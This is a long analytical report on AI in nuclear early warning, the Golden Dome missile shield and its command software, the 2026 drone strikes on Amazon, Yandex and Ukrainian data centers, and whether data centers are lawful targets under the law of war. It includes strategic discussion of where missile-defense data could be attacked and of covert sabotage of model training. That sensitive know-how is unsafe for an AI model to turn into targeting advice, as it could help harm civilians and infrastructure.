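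Suppose the second report comes from an AI tool that has only reworded the satellite alert. It adds no evidence, so the probability of an attack is still 17 percent, but a president who mistakes it for independent confirmation will put it at 98 percent. Given the losses assumed in the earlier launch calculation, 17 percent was enough to justify dispersing missiles, and 98 percent would justify launching them.

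Track records are hard to interpret. Rhombus Power, a company with a $200 million Air Force contract, sells software that predicts military events. The software made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 were accurate, according to The New Republic. That 78 percent accuracy rate is hard to judge without knowing how difficult the predictions were or how many of the errors were false alarms. The company says its software helped calm a crisis between India and Pakistan, as optimists hope such systems will, by showing that activity at Pakistani bases was not preparation for nuclear use.

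Both camps want a person to make the decision, and both think AI could improve detection. They disagree mainly about whether leaders would use the extra minutes to question a warning or would simply act sooner. Shanahan proposes that officials disclose any use of generative AI in the assessments behind nuclear options. This would take little effort and would help with the problem in the calculation, because a president who knew that both reports came from the same satellite would know not to count them as separate evidence.

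### Russian and Chinese early warning

Russia began launching its current warning satellites, called Tundra, in 2015 but has put up only a handful. It therefore has to rely more on its ring of large ground radars, which detect missiles later than satellites do. These include the radars at Armavir and Orsk that Ukraine attacked.

The best-known false alarm came in September 1983, when Soviet satellites, the predecessors of Russia's current warning system, mistook sunlight reflected from clouds for a handful of American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported a malfunction, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more missiles. A modern system might classify the sunlight correctly. But if it mistook the sunlight for missiles and presented the attack as nearly certain, an officer would find it harder than Petrov did to overrule it.

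Russia also reportedly keeps a Soviet-era system called Perimeter. According to the Modern War Institute, it is semiautomated and would pass launch authority down the chain of command if a nuclear strike cut off the leadership. Such a system can put leaders under less pressure to launch quickly, because they know retaliation doesn't depend on their survival. But it also makes it much more dangerous if the leadership is mistakenly reported as cut off.

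China used to need early warning less than the United States or Russia did, because its leaders planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, possibly days later. The Pentagon's 2025 report on the Chinese military describes a move toward "early warning counterstrike", a posture close to launch on warning, in which a country fires after detecting incoming missiles but before they land. The Pentagon estimates that China has loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos. China's warning satellites can reportedly detect a long-range missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center within three or four minutes. In 2019, President Putin said Russia was helping China build a warning system.

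Beijing hasn't publicly announced the change, and it still promises never to use nuclear weapons first. Chinese strategists can argue that firing at an enemy whose missiles are already on the way would keep that promise, but this is true only if the warning is correct.

When China's leaders planned to retaliate days after an attack, they had time to investigate what the attacker had meant to hit. With a launch-on-warning option, if conventional ballistic missiles were heading for a data center in Inner Mongolia, leaders might have to decide before impact whether the missiles carried nuclear warheads and whether the target was the silos in the same part of the country. There is little public evidence of how China uses AI in its warning system, although the PLA has asked suppliers for tools that combine data from many sensors.

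### Golden Dome

President Trump ordered the American missile shield on January 27, 2025, a week into his second term. The order, first called "The Iron Dome for America", required the Pentagon to plan a defense against missiles from Russia and China as well as weaker states. It compared the effort to Ronald Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative of the 1980s (Aerospace Corporation, 2025).

The plan combines existing weapons with new ones. Ground- and ship-based systems would shoot at missiles or warheads later in their flight, while interceptors in orbit would attack missiles in the boost phase, the first three to five minutes, when their engines are still burning. The Pentagon kept the design secret for most of the program's life. In September 2026 the program's director, General Michael Guetlein, described two stages, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against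 Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first, due by 2028, would connect existing systems to defend against "rogue" states and against decapitation, a surprise attack on the country's leaders. The second, due by 2035, would add newer technology such as directed-energy weapons.

The first stage is therefore directly connected to nuclear command, because the leaders it protects include the only person who can order an American nuclear launch. If someone disabled the shield during a crisis by attacking its computers, officials would have good reason to fear that an attack on Washington was next.

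Guetlein calls the command software the "glue layer". General Gregory Guillot of Northern Command told Congress that it has to bring "probably a dozen or more" separate command systems together on one screen, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. Nine companies are building it. They divide the work among themselves, brief Guetlein every week, and can vote to expel a member that doesn't do its share. Molinelli (2026) wrote in *Anduril and Palantir reported to be leading on GOLDEN DOME software* that Anduril and Palantir will also supply AI to speed up command and control. Palantir makes the Maven targeting software too, so a foreign planner could easily suspect that the two systems have more in common than their supplier.

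AI could also reduce the number of people involved. The Army wants to relieve crews of tasks such as checking that clocks match satellite time, according to ExecutiveGov. In August 2026, Lockheed Martin demonstrated a prototype for the defense of Guam that used AI to analyze the air picture and quickly recommended which weapons should fire (Lockheed Martin 2026).

Automation is more tempting in missile defense than in nuclear command, because a wasted interceptor does much less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch. But automating boost-phase interception would still be dangerous. If a space-based interceptor hit a Russian rocket carrying a weather satellite, that would be a surprise attack on Russia.

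The cost depends on what the shield is supposed to stop. Guetlein puts it at $185 billion over ten years. *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026), from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), estimates $1.2 trillion over twenty years for a system with the capabilities in the president's order. CBO had to design its own version because the Pentagon would not share its plans. Space-based interceptors account for about 60 percent of that version's cost.

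Space-based interceptors are expensive because satellites in low orbits keep moving, so only a few are close enough to a given launch site at any moment. CBO calculated that 7,800 satellites could engage ten long-range missiles launched at nearly the same time, or 780 satellites per missile (*CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost*, 2026). The satellites would last only five years. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Golden Dome Shield to Cost $1.2 Trillion, Watchdog Says* (2026) reported that even the full system would probably fail against an all-out attack. Lamb and Grego (2026) reach the conclusion stated in their title, *Golden Dome Is Technologically and Financially Infeasible*.

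By late 2026 the command software was further along than the weapons. It had undergone several tests, including one at White Sands, New Mexico, in June, and an official said it had "passed with flying colors", although the Pentagon released few details (DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026)). Twelve companies competing to build the space-based interceptors had passed ground tests, and flight tests were due to begin in 2027. A final test, in which an interceptor must destroy a missile in flight, is planned for 2029. Guetlein has conceded that these interceptors may be unaffordable, according to Defense One's *Space Force picks firms to develop Golden Dome’s space-based interceptors* (2026).

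Funding was also uncertain. Congress had provided nearly $25 billion in 2025, but the Pentagon asked for almost all of the program's 2027 funding through a special budget bill that may never pass. Senate appropriators proposed $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget and asked for an independent cost estimate. *Former DoD Official Warns Golden Dome May Not Outlive Trump Presidency* (Waterman, 2026) reported doubts about whether a program so closely associated with one president could outlast his time in office. The tracking satellites and command software look safer from cancellation than the space-based interceptors, because the armed forces could use them without the rest of the system.

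### Tracking satellites and where their data goes

American infrared satellites already serve both nuclear and conventional operations. The satellites that watch for an attack on the United States also detect shorter-range missiles. In January 2020, they helped warn American troops in Iraq of an Iranian attack. Blinding them in a regional war would be what Acton calls an incidental attack.

Golden Dome will add to this overlap. According to SOFX, two HBTSS demonstration satellites launched in 2024 can follow a missile throughout its flight and send targeting data to interceptors. The U.S. Space Force announced that the Space Development Agency ordered 36 more tracking satellites in July 2026 for about $1.75 billion. Aviation Week's *Wider Roles Eyed For Golden Dome Command And Control* reported that American forces overseas could also adopt the command software. If they do, regional and homeland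 defense could share software as well as satellites.

As with Starlink, an enemy would have to destroy many of these satellites to have much effect, so it might prefer to attack the places where their data is combined.

Much of that processing now takes place at military ground stations. Some may move into orbit, because sending data to the ground and back takes too long for missile interception. Asked whether Golden Dome would need computing in space, James O'Brien of US Space Command answered, "I can't see it without it", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Data Centers in Space Could Enable Golden Dome*. Google plans to launch test satellites for an orbital data center in 2027, and SpaceX has proposed a network of a million satellites. If one company's orbiting computers both trained AI models and processed missile tracks, an attacker would find the two uses even harder to separate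 than if they ran in different rooms of the same building.

The third possibility is a commercial cloud on the ground. The Pentagon's cloud contracts would allow it to process secret data in such a cloud, but public descriptions of Golden Dome don't specify whether missile-warning data will go there. There is much better evidence of dependence on commercial companies for the network that carries the data. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the Space Data Network is supposed to move information from warning and tracking sensors to interceptors in near real time and give military leaders secure communications. SpaceX received a $2.29 billion agreement in May 2026 to develop the network's backbone, according to Janes.

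Viasat, whose modems Russian hackers disabled in 2022, will build the network's operations center under a contract worth up to $450 million. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Taps Viasat for $450 Million Golden Dome Data Relay Operations Center* (2026) reported that the SpaceX backbone can't yet communicate directly with other military satellites, including missile trackers. The Space Force is considering 12 or 13 translator satellites, which would cost roughly $1 billion.

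### How a missile shield could make AI compute a target

The danger for the defender is losing the computers that run the missile defense system. The interceptors would be intact, but crews might no longer know which missile to shoot at or which weapon to fire. CBO's design reduces this risk by letting each layer of interceptors work alone if it loses contact with national command. People outside the program cannot tell whether the Pentagon's design does the same.

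A commercial training campus would matter much less. Software that guides an interceptor has to respond within seconds and probably runs close to the sensors or weapons. It would keep running without the campus, as would the models on classified networks. The United States would face a sudden loss only if the campus also hosted the command software or processed the missile tracks.

A working American shield threatens a rival because it can stop a much larger share of the missiles that survive a first strike than of a full arsenal. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a country has 300 nuclear missiles and the shield can stop 20. If the country launches everything, 280 get through, and the shield hardly matters. But if an American first strike has already destroyed 270, only 30 are left to retaliate with, and 10 get through. If better AI lets the shield stop 28, the improvement is trivial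 against the full arsenal, but it reduces the retaliation after a first strike from 10 missiles to 2.

Russia and China worry about this combination of attack and defense. In a joint statement quoted in The New Republic, they objected that Golden Dome ignores the "inseparable interrelationship" between offensive and defensive weapons. They also objected to "left-of-launch" operations, which disable missiles before launch through hacking, sabotage or bombing. Guetlein has said that Golden Dome will include such operations. AI that helped find mobile launchers would make both attack and defense more effective, and losing that AI would also close the damage-limitation window.

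A rival could respond without attacking any computers, by building more missiles, jamming the satellites or adding decoys. Each extra missile would probably cost far less than the hundreds of satellites that CBO's design needs to stop it. The Modern War Institute essay raises the more worrying possibility that rivals might automate part of their retaliation. North Korea announced in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system.

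In peacetime, Golden Dome gives Russia or China only a weak reason to attack American AI compute, especially while its most ambitious parts are unbuilt. The reason is stronger in a crisis, when there is no time to build more missiles and a cyberattack on Golden Dome's software might look like the quickest way to protect a threatened arsenal. American leaders would know this, so if a rival disabled a data center and said it only wanted to slow AI research, they would have to consider whether it was also trying to weaken the shield.

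## 2026: data centers attacked in two wars

In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon data centers in the Gulf. In October, after weeks of Russian attacks on data centers in Ukraine, Ukrainian drones hit sites where the Russian technology company Yandex trained AI models. Because Russia is a nuclear power, the Yandex strikes are the closest real case to the one the entanglement argument describes. Russia's reported responses were all conventional.

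### Iranian drones hit Amazon

The war in the Gulf began in February with American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran, which retaliated with missiles and drones against neighbors that host American forces. Before sunrise on March 1, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defense think tank RUSI. RUSI considers it highly likely that Iran meant to hit them, because Iran's other strikes in the Gulf had been fairly precise and this type of drone can easily hit something as large as a data center.

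A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged the same morning, but it is less clear that Iran was aiming at it. RUSI blames debris from a strike nearby. A Reuters report, carried in The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), describes damage to infrastructure near the facility. But Kahn's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026) reports that Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran had hit the site on purpose. Outsiders still can't tell whether Fars was telling the truth or claiming credit for an accident, and leaders who had to interpret such a strike within hours would find it even harder.

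Iranian attacks damaged Amazon's sites in Bahrain again in March and April, according to SMEX, a Lebanese digital rights group. The repeated hits make it more likely that Iran was targeting Amazon's sites there, at least in the later attacks.

### What Iran knew about the sites

Fars said the Bahrain attack was meant to identify the data centers' role "in supporting the enemy’s military and intelligence activities". On this account, Iran attacked partly to find out whether the sites supported military operations, presumably by watching whether American or Israeli operations suffered. RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether either country used the sites for military work.

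Iran had some grounds for suspicion. Amazon is one of the Pentagon's main cloud suppliers, and both Amazon and Google have long-term contracts with the Israeli military. American forces were using the targeting software Maven against Iran. RUSI notes that Maven runs on Amazon's cloud, and Kahn says the American military ran Claude on that cloud too.

All of this evidence is about the company, not the buildings that Iran hit. The Pentagon's rules require its data to stay on American territory unless an official authorizes another place. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim, and it is not publicly known whether the strikes interrupted any American military computing. American forces were still using Claude against Iran more than two weeks later, so the copies they relied on were probably running elsewhere.

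If Fars described Iran's motive accurately, the strikes are a real example of perceived entanglement, because Iran suspected that the sites had a military role and attacked without being able to confirm it. But RUSI suggests other motives that would apply even if the sites had no military role. The Gulf states have spent heavily to attract American technology companies, and drone strikes damage their reputation as a safe place to invest. The strikes also disrupted daily life in countries that had hoped to stay out of the war.

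Ten days after the first strikes, Iran's Tasnim news agency published a list of around 30 sites linked to Google, Microsoft, Palantir, IBM, Nvidia and Oracle. According to SMEX, Tasnim said that American companies whose technology the Israeli military used were legitimate targets. In March the Revolutionary Guards, the most powerful branch of Iran's armed forces, also named Apple as a target. Palantir clearly has a military role because it makes Maven, but Apple mostly sells phones and computers to the public. The Guards may therefore have cared as much about a company's nationality as about its military work.

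SMEX cites civil society reports that American and Israeli forces also struck at least two data centers in Tehran, one of them reportedly linked to the Guards. The evidence for these strikes is weaker than for those on Amazon's data centers, because Amazon itself described the damage.

### Services and data lost in the Gulf

Amazon reported structural damage, interrupted power, and water damage from firefighting. The outages affected banks, the taxi and delivery service Careem, two payment companies, and the business software company Snowflake. Pure DC, a British data center operator, suffered damage to one of its sites in the UAE and paused all its investments in the region.

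Cloud companies prepare for accidents by dividing each region into "availability zones", separate clusters of buildings, so that a single fire or power failure should not affect more than one. This works well for independent failures, but an attacker can hit two zones on the same morning. Amazon's services in the region were still disrupted six months later. In September the company concluded that it was "unable to restore access to the resources and data" stored only at two of the damaged sites, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Most customers had already recovered by restoring backups or copying data to other regions. The same methods would save a trained AI model.

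### Russia's strikes on Ukrainian data centers

On September 23, a Russian strike cut off fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv, according to *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026). Over the next two weeks, the Russian Defense Ministry announced a series of strikes on data centers and said each time that the sites served Ukraine's armed forces.

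The ministry's most specific claim was that the DataGroup center in Kyiv processed and transmitted intelligence for the Ukrainian military, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits DataGroup Data Center in Kiev Providing Ukraine Intel* (2026). On September 27 it said that centers belonging to Omega Telecom and the phone company Kyivstar had supplied Ukrainian troops with high-speed internet, and that the strikes had forced the troops into a "digital detox", according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Sputnik's *Russia Hits De Novo Data Processing Center Working for Ukrainian Military* (2026) describes another Kyiv target as a main exchange point for internet traffic. On October 6 the ministry named four more data centers in several cities, according to Sputnik's *Russia Hits Data Centers in Major Ukrainian Cities* (2026).

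By October 8, Russia had damaged or destroyed data centers belonging to at least eight companies, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). The ministry's claims are plausible in general, since soldiers use commercial internet connections and Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, runs on a public cloud. But outsiders can't check what was on the servers Russia hit, and the attacks also disrupted civilian internet service and television broadcasts.

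Delta may not have been in any of these buildings. Ukraine stores critical data on servers in allied European countries, according to *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026). Russia would probably have to attack a NATO member to destroy that data. Russia requires companies to store data inside the country, which keeps the data away from foreign governments but within range of Ukrainian drones.

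### Ukraine's strikes on Yandex, Sberbank and VKontakte

Ukraine began hitting Russian data centers on October 8. Its first three targets belonged to Yandex, which runs Russia's main search engine as well as taxi, payment and cloud services. The others served Sberbank, the country's largest bank, and VKontakte, a social network similar to Facebook.

| Date | Place | Company | Reported damage | AI computing at the site |
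|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 8 | Sasovo, Ryazan region | Yandex | Fire and complete shutdown | Two supercomputers |
| October 9 | Kaluga | Yandex | Several modules out of action | None reported |
| October 11 | Vladimir | Yandex | Complete shutdown | One supercomputer, Galushkin |
| October 14 | Balakovo, Saratov region | Sberbank | Not disclosed | AI hub, reportedly still under construction |
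| October 18 | St. Petersburg | VKontakte | Not disclosed | None reported |

Reports count the supercomputers differently. The Associated Press mentions the two at Sasovo, Antoniuk adds Galushkin, and the Council on Foreign Relations places all three of Yandex's supercomputers at the sites that Ukraine hit. These accounts are compatible if the Associated Press left out Galushkin, the machine at Vladimir. Yandex had not disclosed by mid-October whether any of the three were damaged, but even an undamaged supercomputer can't train a model while its building is shut down.

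Yandex had practiced for the loss of one of its six data centers, but Ukraine hit three in four days. If all six were the same size and carried equal loads, losing one would have increased the load on each of the others by 20 percent, and losing three completely would have doubled it. A company can keep enough spare capacity to cover the loss of one fairly cheaply, but covering the loss of three means leaving half its computers idle in normal times.

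The effects spread far beyond the company. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers, and arbitration courts reportedly had to postpone hearings. Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026) reported problems at a St. Petersburg airport and with services that people with diabetes use to monitor their blood sugar. Some users of Yandex's payment service said they couldn't access their money to buy food. People in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan, which had no part in the war, had trouble ordering taxis.

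On November 10, Yandex said it had restored 97.16 percent of cloud customers' data. The company blamed the permanent loss of the rest on critical equipment damage and on customers who had kept no backups on its platform, according to Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026). Most services were working again by then, but full repairs could take up to six months, according to a Kommersant report cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026).

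### How much AI compute Russia lost

The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, roughly a ninth of the computing power in operation at New Carlisle. According to the Moscow Times, the facilities that Ukraine hit in October accounted for about 11 percent of Russia's data center capacity. If both figures refer to the same three sites, Russia's data centers have a total capacity of about 1,045 megawatts, close to that of New Carlisle alone.

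Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the activist group Internet Protection Society, told the Associated Press that the strikes put Russia far behind in the AI race. The Council on Foreign Relations expects almost no effect on the global race, because Russia was already far behind. It cites a university close to the Kremlin, which estimated that Russia trailed the American and Chinese leaders by up to five years. But the Council does expect the strikes to set back Russia's own AI work. Yandex's supercomputers use Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia will struggle to replace because it lacks access to advanced chips.

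The setback depends heavily on whether those chips survived the fires and water. If they did, Yandex could move them to another building and resume training once it had enough power and cooling. If not, the delay could last much longer than the repairs, because Yandex may be unable to get replacements even if it can pay for them.

Ukraine's main purpose does not appear to have been slowing Russian AI. President Zelensky presented the attack on Sasovo as retaliation, telling reporters "We hit back" after saying that Russia was still attacking Ukrainian data centers. *Ukraine’s Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) describes the strikes as continuing a campaign against large Russian businesses, in which Ukraine had already hit the warehouses of online retailers. Yandex was an attractive target for that campaign because many Russians depended on a small number of its buildings.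 Nick Reiners of the consultancy Eurasia Group called the company's data centers "an excellent target" in Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine’s strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services*.

### Russia's response

On October 10, two days after the attack on Sasovo, Russia struck a data center in Odesa belonging to the internet provider Tenet and a facility of the bank UkrSibbank in Kyiv. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said on October 13 that the government was discussing the attacks on Russian data centers. President Putin held a meeting on cybersecurity the next day but did not mention the strikes in its public part.

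Speaking about data centers at a business forum on October 15, Putin said of Ukraine, "They started it. They shouldn’t have started it," and added that Russia had begun to respond. The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) took this to be about the strikes against Yandex and Sberbank. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) found it unclear whether he meant those strikes or Russia's own. If he was talking only about data centers, he was wrong, because Russia's attacks in September came first. He may have meant the wider exchange of attacks on energy and other infrastructure.

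These reports of Putin's and Peskov's remarks mention no nuclear threat and no change in the alert level of Russia's nuclear forces. This is fairly good evidence that Moscow did not publicly make a nuclear threat over the data centers, because governments make such threats to be heard. It is much weaker evidence that Russia took no quieter steps, such as moving a few mobile missiles, which it would not need to announce. Russian officials were still willing to use alarming language, and in the same month Dmitry Medvedev threatened a full-scale war in space over the Rassvet satellites.

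The October strikes are therefore a test of whether a nuclear power will make nuclear threats simply because an enemy has destroyed some of its AI compute. Russia apparently made no such threats, even though its 2024 doctrine allows it to consider a nuclear response when large numbers of drones cross its border.

The strikes are a poor test of whether a government would mistake such an attack for the start of a disarming strike. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and none of the five sites has a known connection to Russia's nuclear command. Russian leaders also had an obvious explanation for the attacks, which they would not have for a surprise attack in peacetime. Their own forces had been carrying out similar strikes on Ukraine for two weeks, and Zelensky described the first Ukrainian attack as retaliation on the day it happened.

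The Gulf strikes are an even weaker test for the United States, because the American company's property that Iran hit was in other countries and the war was already under way.

### How companies and governments are protecting data centers

Yandex responded by opening new cloud zones in secret locations and turning on backups by default, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia’s Google says nearly 3% of its data was lost*. Secrecy makes a data center harder to attack, but a foreign government that finds an undisclosed one might reasonably wonder whether it is secret because it does military work.

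The Russian government also discussed protecting Yandex's sites with help from the Defense Ministry. It was not clear why nearby air defenses had failed to stop the drones, although Reiners said that Russia has too few to cover such a large country. More air defenses would protect the servers but also put soldiers and military radars beside a commercial data center. An enemy who wanted to destroy only the servers might then have to attack the air defenses first.

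The UAE faces a similar problem. It had planned a single 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of capacity, about 43 times as much as the three Yandex sites. According to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, officials will now probably spread most of the project across the country. They are also considering building some of it underground and adding blast-resistant concrete, backup power and cooling, interceptors and jamming equipment.

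G42, the Emirati company leading the project, told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it reviewed the details continuously. Reuters could not determine how close the government was to a final plan or how much the changes would cost.

Dispersal reduces what an attacker can gain from a single strike. But the chips in a training run have to exchange data constantly, which is harder over long distances. The dispersed sites would therefore suit inference better than the largest training runs, unless the builders connected them with very fast links.

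Two of Reuters' sources said officials might put the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and northeast of the country, have suitable ranges. Moving the data there could make the commercial sites less entangled with the armed forces, but only if the military moved its computing as well as its stored files. If it kept running its AI models at the commercial sites, an attack on those sites would still disrupt its work.

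The first phase of the project, Stargate UAE, will probably stay where it is. It is a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, Oracle and other American companies. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video threatening it and showing a map of its supposed location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. A drone that missed the base could hit the campus, and people at the base might mistake an attack on the campus for an attack on the base.

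Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser. Iran could point to this as a sign that the campus serves the security services, regardless of what its computers are used for.

Iran renewed its threats in October, as talks with the United States stalled. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads its Supreme National Security Council, threatened "cables, data centers, AI facilities and other sites in the region" if heavy fighting resumed, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). On October 21 a senior Revolutionary Guards official said Iran could target seven internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz. Two Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had drawn up detailed plans to attack undersea cables, and one said Iran would try to prevent repairs.

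The cables under the strait carry less than 1 percent of international bandwidth, so cutting them would have a limited effect on the rest of the world. The effect on a data center in the Gulf could be much greater. Its chips would be intact, but customers abroad might be unable to use them until operators rerouted traffic over land.

Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute thinks Iran's threats are meant to make Gulf governments and American executives fear for their investments and press President Trump to avoid another war. On this reading, Iran has singled out AI facilities because they are expensive and American companies care about them. Their military use and the models they might train would matter much less.

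## 2026: when a data center may lawfully be attacked

A data center can become a lawful target if it is put to military use, but retaliation is not a lawful reason to attack one. In the attacks of 2026, Russia and Iran linked the sites they hit to enemy forces, while Ukraine's president spoke mainly of hitting back. *Data Centers as Military Objectives* (Milanovic and Schmitt, 2026) examines four major legal questions that the Russian and Ukrainian attacks raise. A strike meant to slow a rival's AI program raises the separate question of whether the attacker may use force at all.

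### The UN Charter and a peacetime strike

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force against each other. The main exceptions are force that the Security Council has authorized and self-defense, which Article 51 allows "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments think a state may also defend itself against an attack that is about to happen. Even on that view, bombing a training run would be hard to justify, because the model doesn't exist yet and its owner may never use it as a weapon.

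The nearest precedent is Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in June 1981, which Israel defended as necessary to stop an Iraqi atomic bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. A government that bombed a data center in peacetime only to slow AI would have a weaker case than Israel had, because a reactor is much closer to a recognized weapon than a half-trained model.

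International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs what each side may attack once they are fighting. It binds aggressor and victim equally, according to Just Security's analysis of the Gulf strikes. It applies as soon as one state engages in hostilities with another. A surprise missile strike on a training campus would therefore start an armed conflict and itself have to comply with that law. If the campus did no military work, the strike would probably violate both humanitarian law and the law on when states may use force.

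### The two-part test

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Russia, Ukraine and China are parties to it, but the United States, Israel and Iran are not. In a war between the United States and China, customary law would apply instead, meaning the rules that states generally follow and regard as obligatory. This usually makes little difference, because the Pentagon's Law of War Manual accepts the treaty's definition of a military objective and the basic rules on proportionality and precautions.

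Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it meets two conditions. It must "make an effective contribution to military action" by its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. Everything else is a civilian object, which nobody may attack. The law has no intermediate category for dual-use objects.

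Michael Schmitt, a specialist in the law of war, explains the test for a military objective in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026). Civilian infrastructure can't be a military objective by nature, so a data center usually becomes one through "use", meaning what it does now, or "purpose", meaning what the enemy intends to do with it. The share of its work that is military is irrelevant to whether it qualifies. A power plant that supplies a command post contributes to military action even if nearly all its electricity goes to households.

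The first part of the test is fairly easy to meet. A data center that processes intelligence or runs targeting software would meet it, but one that only stores personnel files on park rangers would not. The second part is stricter, because the advantage from the attack has to be military and can't be speculative. Some motives analysts attributed to Iran, such as frightening investors and pressuring American executives, would not count.

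In case of doubt, the attacker must presume that the object is civilian. The law sets no percentage for how sure a commander has to be. In the hypothetical case of the American planner, the flagged Chinese sites had about a one-in-six chance of doing strategic work, and that evidence alone would fall far short of justifying an attack.

### Proportionality and precautions

An attack on a military objective is still unlawful if the attacker expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker must also take all feasible precautions to reduce that harm. For instance, if a cyberattack could cut off an army's access to its files without destroying the data center, the attacker might have to use that instead of a missile.

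Civilian harm includes deaths, injuries and damage to civilian objects, both from the explosion and from later effects the attacker could foresee. According to Just Security, lawyers agree that inconvenience doesn't count. Losing access to a bank account would count only if it led to physical harm, such as severe hunger. They haven't settled whether disabling a civilian system without damaging it counts as harm. An attacker may have trouble foreseeing the later effects, because cloud companies rarely disclose which services run in which building.

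The engineers inside a data center are civilians, so an attacker has to count harm to them as civilian harm. *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) warns that an aggressive enemy might argue that people who refine AI models for finding military targets are taking a direct part in the fighting, and so would lose their protection while doing that work. Maintaining a cloud that an army happens to use is a much weaker basis for that argument.

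Moffet and Travers (2026) take a stricter view in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*. They argue that the law generally prohibits attacks on data centers, because a bomb can't single out military servers and because hospitals, water systems and aid agencies may depend on the same building. They are right that the harm can spread widely. But most lawyers treat a building in military use as a single target, so the presence of civilian servers doesn't by itself make an attack indiscriminate. Their stronger argument is about proportionality, which depends on what is running in the building.

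### Backups, buildings and data

Lawyers disagree about whether backups protect a data center. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, argues that an attacker should assess the military advantage without regard to backups elsewhere. Just Security similarly concludes that destroying one of several copies still gives a definite advantage, but a small one, which justifies less civilian harm. But Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy think, in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), that if an army keeps the same satellite images in several places, destroying one server might not give enough advantage to make that server a military objective.

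The words "in the circumstances" support Alcala and Nasu's view, since a working backup is surely one of the circumstances. Their view is less convincing when the attacker plans to destroy all the copies, because a commander may consider the advantage of the wider operation. It also applies better to files than to chips, because an army with a perfect copy of its model can still lose half its capacity to run it.

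Lawyers also dispute how much of a site an attacker may treat as one target. If a campus has separate buildings, only those in military use can be military objectives. If military and civilian servers share a building, most lawyers treat the whole building as a military objective. Schmitt holds a minority view that the rest of the building stays civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and hit only that part.

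The United States and Israel treat the building as one target and also hold that an attacker judging proportionality doesn't have to count damage to the civilian parts of an indivisible military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says the attacker must count it. This disagreement could decide whether an attack on a cloud data center is lawful, because nearly everything a bomb destroys may be civilian servers. The American position is awkward because American companies own so many of these buildings, and an enemy could cite that position to justify attacking them.

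Governments also disagree about whether data is an object. UNIDIR (2026) contrasts restrictive national positions, which exclude data, with expansive ones, which include it. If data is an object, an attacker has to weigh the loss of a hospital's records or a company's only copy of a trained model. Otherwise, only the damaged disks and any physical consequences matter.

Humanitarian law treats a cyber operation as an "attack" if it is likely to injure people or damage objects. The Tallinn Manual, a study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts would also include some cases in which a system stops working. Overheating chips until they break would clearly be an attack, but altering the numbers in a half-trained model might not be, because every machine would remain intact. If it is not, the targeting rules would give a civilian AI project little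 protection against the covert sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang put near the bottom of their escalation ladder, although other rules of international law might still prohibit it.

### Training, contracts and money

For frontier AI, the most important dispute is whether training a model that an army may later use gives the campus a military "purpose". Schmitt requires reliable evidence that the enemy will put the object itself to military use, not just that it could. Alcala and Nasu read "purpose" more broadly. They think a contract for military use can be enough to show what the enemy intends, and that computers with exceptional processing power might qualify because an army could turn to them. Their example of such power is El Capitan, the supercomputer that simulates American warheads.

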